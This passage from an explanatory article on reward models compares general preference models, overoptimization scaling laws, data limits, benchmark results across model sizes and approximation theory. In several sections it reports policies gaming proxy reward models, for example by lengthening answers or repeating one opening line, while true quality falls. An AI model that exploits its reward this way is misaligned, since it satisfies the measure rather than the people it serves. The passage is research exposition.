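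### Models that score pairs

A network that takes both responses as input and predicts the log-odds directly can represent any cycle, but its input has twice as many coordinates. With ten coordinates per response, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula ε^(−d/β) gives 10¹⁰ cells for a score and 10²⁰ for a general function of two responses. Comparing every pair among 500 responses also takes 124,750 evaluations, while scoring them with a reward model takes 500.

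*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a cheaper method, the General Preference Model, which processes each response once and gives it a vector instead of a score. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ can be

v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′,

which is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors of length 0.895, spaced 120 degrees apart, represent the 2/3 cycle exactly. If the language model's internal vectors have 2,048 coordinates, each extra output number adds only 2,048 weights.

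But a vector of two numbers can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. All the responses that lose to a given vector lie within 180 degrees of it on the same side, and responses within such a half-plane can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer vectors can handle some of these cases but not all, since for any fixed length there is a cycle whose members can't all lose to the same response. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector, so that a response with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle.

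Representing every possible pattern takes far more numbers. N responses have N(N − 1)/2 pairwise log-odds, and scores account for N − 1 of them, which leaves (N − 1)(N − 2)/2, or 124,251 additional numbers for 500 responses. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) estimates this remainder directly and reports that the computation required rises rapidly with N.

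Huang and colleagues trained all three types of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Output for each response | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vector of 2 numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Vector of 4 numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score and vector of 2 | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Score and vector of 4 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The hybrid model gained at most 1.7 percentage points over a single score, while switching from Gemma 2B to Llama 3.1 8B gained about 14. Most of the test involves picking the one good answer among four, which a single score can do perfectly, so it is not a good measure of how well a model handles cycles. On synthetic data with a cycle of three responses and a fourth that beats them all, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than vectors of four numbers, and vectors of two numbers failed to capture the cycle.

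Without a single score, there may be no best response for a policy to choose. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 2/3 cycle, this policy picks each response with probability 1/3, and every response then wins against it half the time. When one response beats all others, the equilibrium always picks that response, even if it wins only narrowly. In the earlier example, it would pick A, which beats B 51% of the time, whereas a policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry score would pick B.

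## Reward model size in practice

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and training the result on comparisons. The reward model is therefore as large as the original language model, typically between half a billion and 70 billion parameters, rather than a size derived from a theorem. Experiments are needed to determine what the extra parameters contribute.

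### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy optimized far enough against it eventually gets worse by people's actual preferences. Researchers call this overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it depends on the size of the reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

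They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

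In both formulas the true reward rises and then falls, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of P. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits proxies of all sizes, while β falls as they grow. True reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If β fell from α/2 to α/3, for example, the peak would move from a divergence (d²) of 7.4 to 55, and the highest true reward would rise by 81%. So a larger proxy mainly allows more optimization before the policy starts to get worse. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's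 training data, and interpret its decline as greater robustness.

The smallest proxies had enough room to store the labels. Each comparison's label carries at most one bit, so the labels contained at most 90,000 bits in total. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a proxy with 3 million parameters could store 6 million bits. More likely, the larger proxies did better because they were already better language models before they saw any comparisons. The experiment can't separate that advantage from the effect of size itself.

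A larger proxy also didn't make up for missing data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, larger ones generally improved faster. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With these methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

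### How much the comparisons allow

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they argue, the best achievable gain in true reward is of order

√(min(log M, K)).

Their derivation treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of those are possible answers to a new prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The expected maximum of n such draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. A divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), about as much as picking the best of e^K responses. The smaller of these two limits on the gain applies, and comparing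 every pair among about √(2M) responses comes within a constant factor of that limit, even with noisy labels. The allowed divergence K should therefore grow only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they picked the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all n. They fitted this peak with a + b√(log M).

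The curve had the same shape for all three sizes. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. It also fitted well in tests on the two smaller proxies where noise reversed a third of the labels. But each size has its own a and b, so a larger proxy can start higher or improve faster. The theory has no term for the number of parameters, and its upper limit holds for any method of using the comparisons, including a network of unlimited size.

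It is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √(log M) with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, while √M fits far worse. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

The theory also leaves out generalization, which is the purpose of a reward model. If rewards are independent, comparisons give no information about a response that nobody compared. But a real reward model generalizes from the responses in its data to similar ones, and all the test prompts in the experiments were new. The experiments therefore support the shape of the curve more than the theory's explanation for it, and a model that generalizes well could in principle exceed the limit.

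### Small and large models on benchmarks

Current benchmark results are mixed on whether larger reward models are better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million curated comparisons. The table compares them with INF-ORM, an earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model that had the best average score among open models at the time. In the hard pairs from RM-Bench, the worse response has the more attractive style. The ties in RewardBench 2 are questions with several equally good answers, which should get similar scores.

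| Starting model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RewardBench 2, factuality | RewardBench 2, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 72.3 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.1 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 67.7 |
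| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 73.8 | 54.0 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters has a higher average score than the one with 70 billion, though it is well behind on factuality and ties. Within each family, larger models do better, mostly on difficult material. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, the smallest Qwen3 model scores 90.3 and the largest 91.9.

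Much of the small models' success comes from the data. In an ablation with an earlier version of the dataset, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on their starting model. About 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Human checking mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while annotators who could use search engines and run code raised it by 3.2.

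The starting model also affects the score. The two reward models with 8 billion parameters had the same training data, but the one based on Llama scored 6.5 points higher on average, which is more than the Qwen3 series gained between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. *RewardBench 2* attributes the higher scores of larger reward models to their stronger base models, and finds that abilities from earlier rounds of training carry over to the reward model.

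Pretraining specifically for reward modeling can also make up for a smaller size. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model, which requires no human labels. After a smaller round of training on human rankings, their 7-billion-parameter model beat one with 72 billion parameters by an average of 5.8 percentage points. But their model scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

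Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind scores 85.0 on RM-Bench, against 73.8 for INF-ORM, which produces only a score. On the older RewardBench, INF-ORM leads 95.1 to 91.0. But good data can help as much as written reasoning. On three benchmarks in *Skill-RM* (2026), the Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters averages 85.6 without any reasoning, while two judges that reason average 86.2 (27 billion parameters) and 84.1 (122 billion).

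The smallest competitive reward models are specialized for particular domains. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes models with 400 million parameters that rival models over 175 times larger on RewardBench's reasoning and safety questions. The small models are weaker at conversation, and attempts to train one that did well in every domain failed.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that some judgments require a large model. In *WorldPM*, they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, ranked by users' votes. More of this training improved the largest model on all six tests with verifiable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science, but improved the middle one on two and the smallest on none. All three models improved at detecting deliberately flawed responses.

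On tests of subjective preference, more training didn't help at any size. Part of the reason is that as the models grew, they relied less on length and formatting, which the human voters and AI judges behind some of these tests tend to reward. With style controlled for, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more training still didn't help.

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on about 800,000 comparisons. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 68% to 79% on difficult exam questions, but only from 66% to 68% on human votes from Chatbot Arena. One would expect this difference if much of a large model's advantage is knowledge, because recognizing the right answer to an exam question requires facts, and storing facts takes parameters. Disagreement among voters limits accuracy at any model size.

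### Reward models in policy training

Benchmarks use fixed responses, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always train a better policy.

*CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models for programming, and the larger ones produced better policies at every step. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that larger reward models trained better chatbots. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3%, though results on code hardly differed.

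In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges of short stories. Each judge compared pairs of stories written by a policy, which was then trained on the verdicts. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. For judges that gave only a verdict, the policy's rating rose by a fitted 136 points with each doubling of the judge's size, and it kept rising when the judge was larger than the policy.

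Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using reward models that checked answers to science questions against a list of criteria. The reward model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best policy, although those with 4 and 8 billion agreed slightly better with the reference labels. The table compares these results with those from the programming and story experiments. Within each column, only the reward model changes.

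| Parameters in the reward model | Programming tests, average | Science answers, share of rubric score | Stories, highest Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | | 0.562 | |
| 1.7 billion | 35.4 | 0.643 | |
| 4 billion | 37.2 | 0.588 | 1,488 |
| 8 billion | 38.6 | 0.506 | 1,549 |
| 14 billion | | | 1,719 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that their larger reward models gave too many answers nearly the same high score. Their training method learns from differences between the scores of several answers to one question, so it learns little when the scores are almost equal.

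The benefit of written reasoning didn't reliably carry over to policy training either. At every size that Raychev and colleagues tested, judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter judge on a fixed set of stories, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight comparisons. In one experiment, a reasoning judge saved partway through its training, at 79.2% agreement, trained a better policy than the same judge at 82.3%. The judges with and without reasoning also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse policies.

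These ratings come from a single learned judge. It gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may favor policies trained by similar judges. When another language model compared the best stories from both kinds of policy, it chose those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in just 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highly rated policy began with the same line. Part of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from closer agreement with one judge's preferences.

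### Why theory asks for more parameters

The theorem by Luo and colleagues prescribed 9 × 10¹³ parameters for ten inputs, while working reward models process thousands of words with a few billion parameters or fewer. One reason for the gap is that the theorem's figure is for a network that turns coordinates into a score, whereas almost all the parameters in a real reward model turn text into coordinates.

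Xie and colleagues' experiments show that the scoring part of a reward model can be small. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on its internal vectors. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates, this layer has 2,049 parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the reference labels was 0.443 when the model wrote its verdict as text and 0.835 with the linear layer. Replacing the linear layer with a network of 64 hidden units, about 131,000 parameters, raised agreement only to 0.840, whereas a linear layer on the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.864.

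Labels from 100 questions were enough to reach 0.805. The language model has already learned its coordinates from ordinary text, so the comparisons or labels are needed only to fit the small scoring part.

Real rewards must also be much simpler than the worst cases in the theorems. Specifying one of the cone patterns used to prove the earlier lower bounds takes one bit per cone, or about 10¹⁴ bits in 20 dimensions. The 26 million comparisons used to train the Skywork models contain at most 26 million bits. If human preferences were as irregular as the cone patterns, no network of any size could learn them from this much data. The models predict preferences on new prompts, so most of what the benchmarks test has far more structure.

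A third difference works in the opposite direction, because training may fail to find a small network that would be good enough, even when one exists. In 2020, Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths on functions with known formulas. On smooth functions, where the approximation theorems are strongest, the trained networks did poorly compared with a method that fits polynomials to the same kind of data. They compared better on functions that were not smooth. Adcock and Dexter also proved that some architecture and training procedure can match the polynomial method, so better training could close this gap.

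But better training can't remove every gap. Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender proved in 2021 that some functions are easy for networks to represent but hard for any method to learn from samples. Even when ReLU networks can approximate a class of functions with an error that falls as P^(−α), however large α is, no method that uses only m values of such a function can guarantee a worst-case error that falls faster than about m^(−1/d).

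A single bump shows why. Divide the ten-dimensional cube into 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and let f be zero except in one cell with center c, where

f(x) = max(0, 1/8 − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x₁₀ − c₁₀|).

A ReLU network with 243 parameters computes f exactly, but a million samples leave at least one cell empty. If every sampled value is zero, that cell could contain the bump, an upside-down bump, or nothing, so any estimate may be wrong by at least 1/8 at the cell's center. Halving this error takes about a thousand times as many samples, while the network stays the same size.

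The bump adds almost nothing to the average error, since its root mean square is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ for inputs spread evenly over the cube. A reward model could miss many such bumps and still do very well on a benchmark. But if it gives zero where the true reward has a deep, narrow dip, nothing stops a policy from moving there during optimization. The reward model can't learn the dip from extra parameters alone. It needs data from that region, or pretraining that lets it infer what happens there from other examples.
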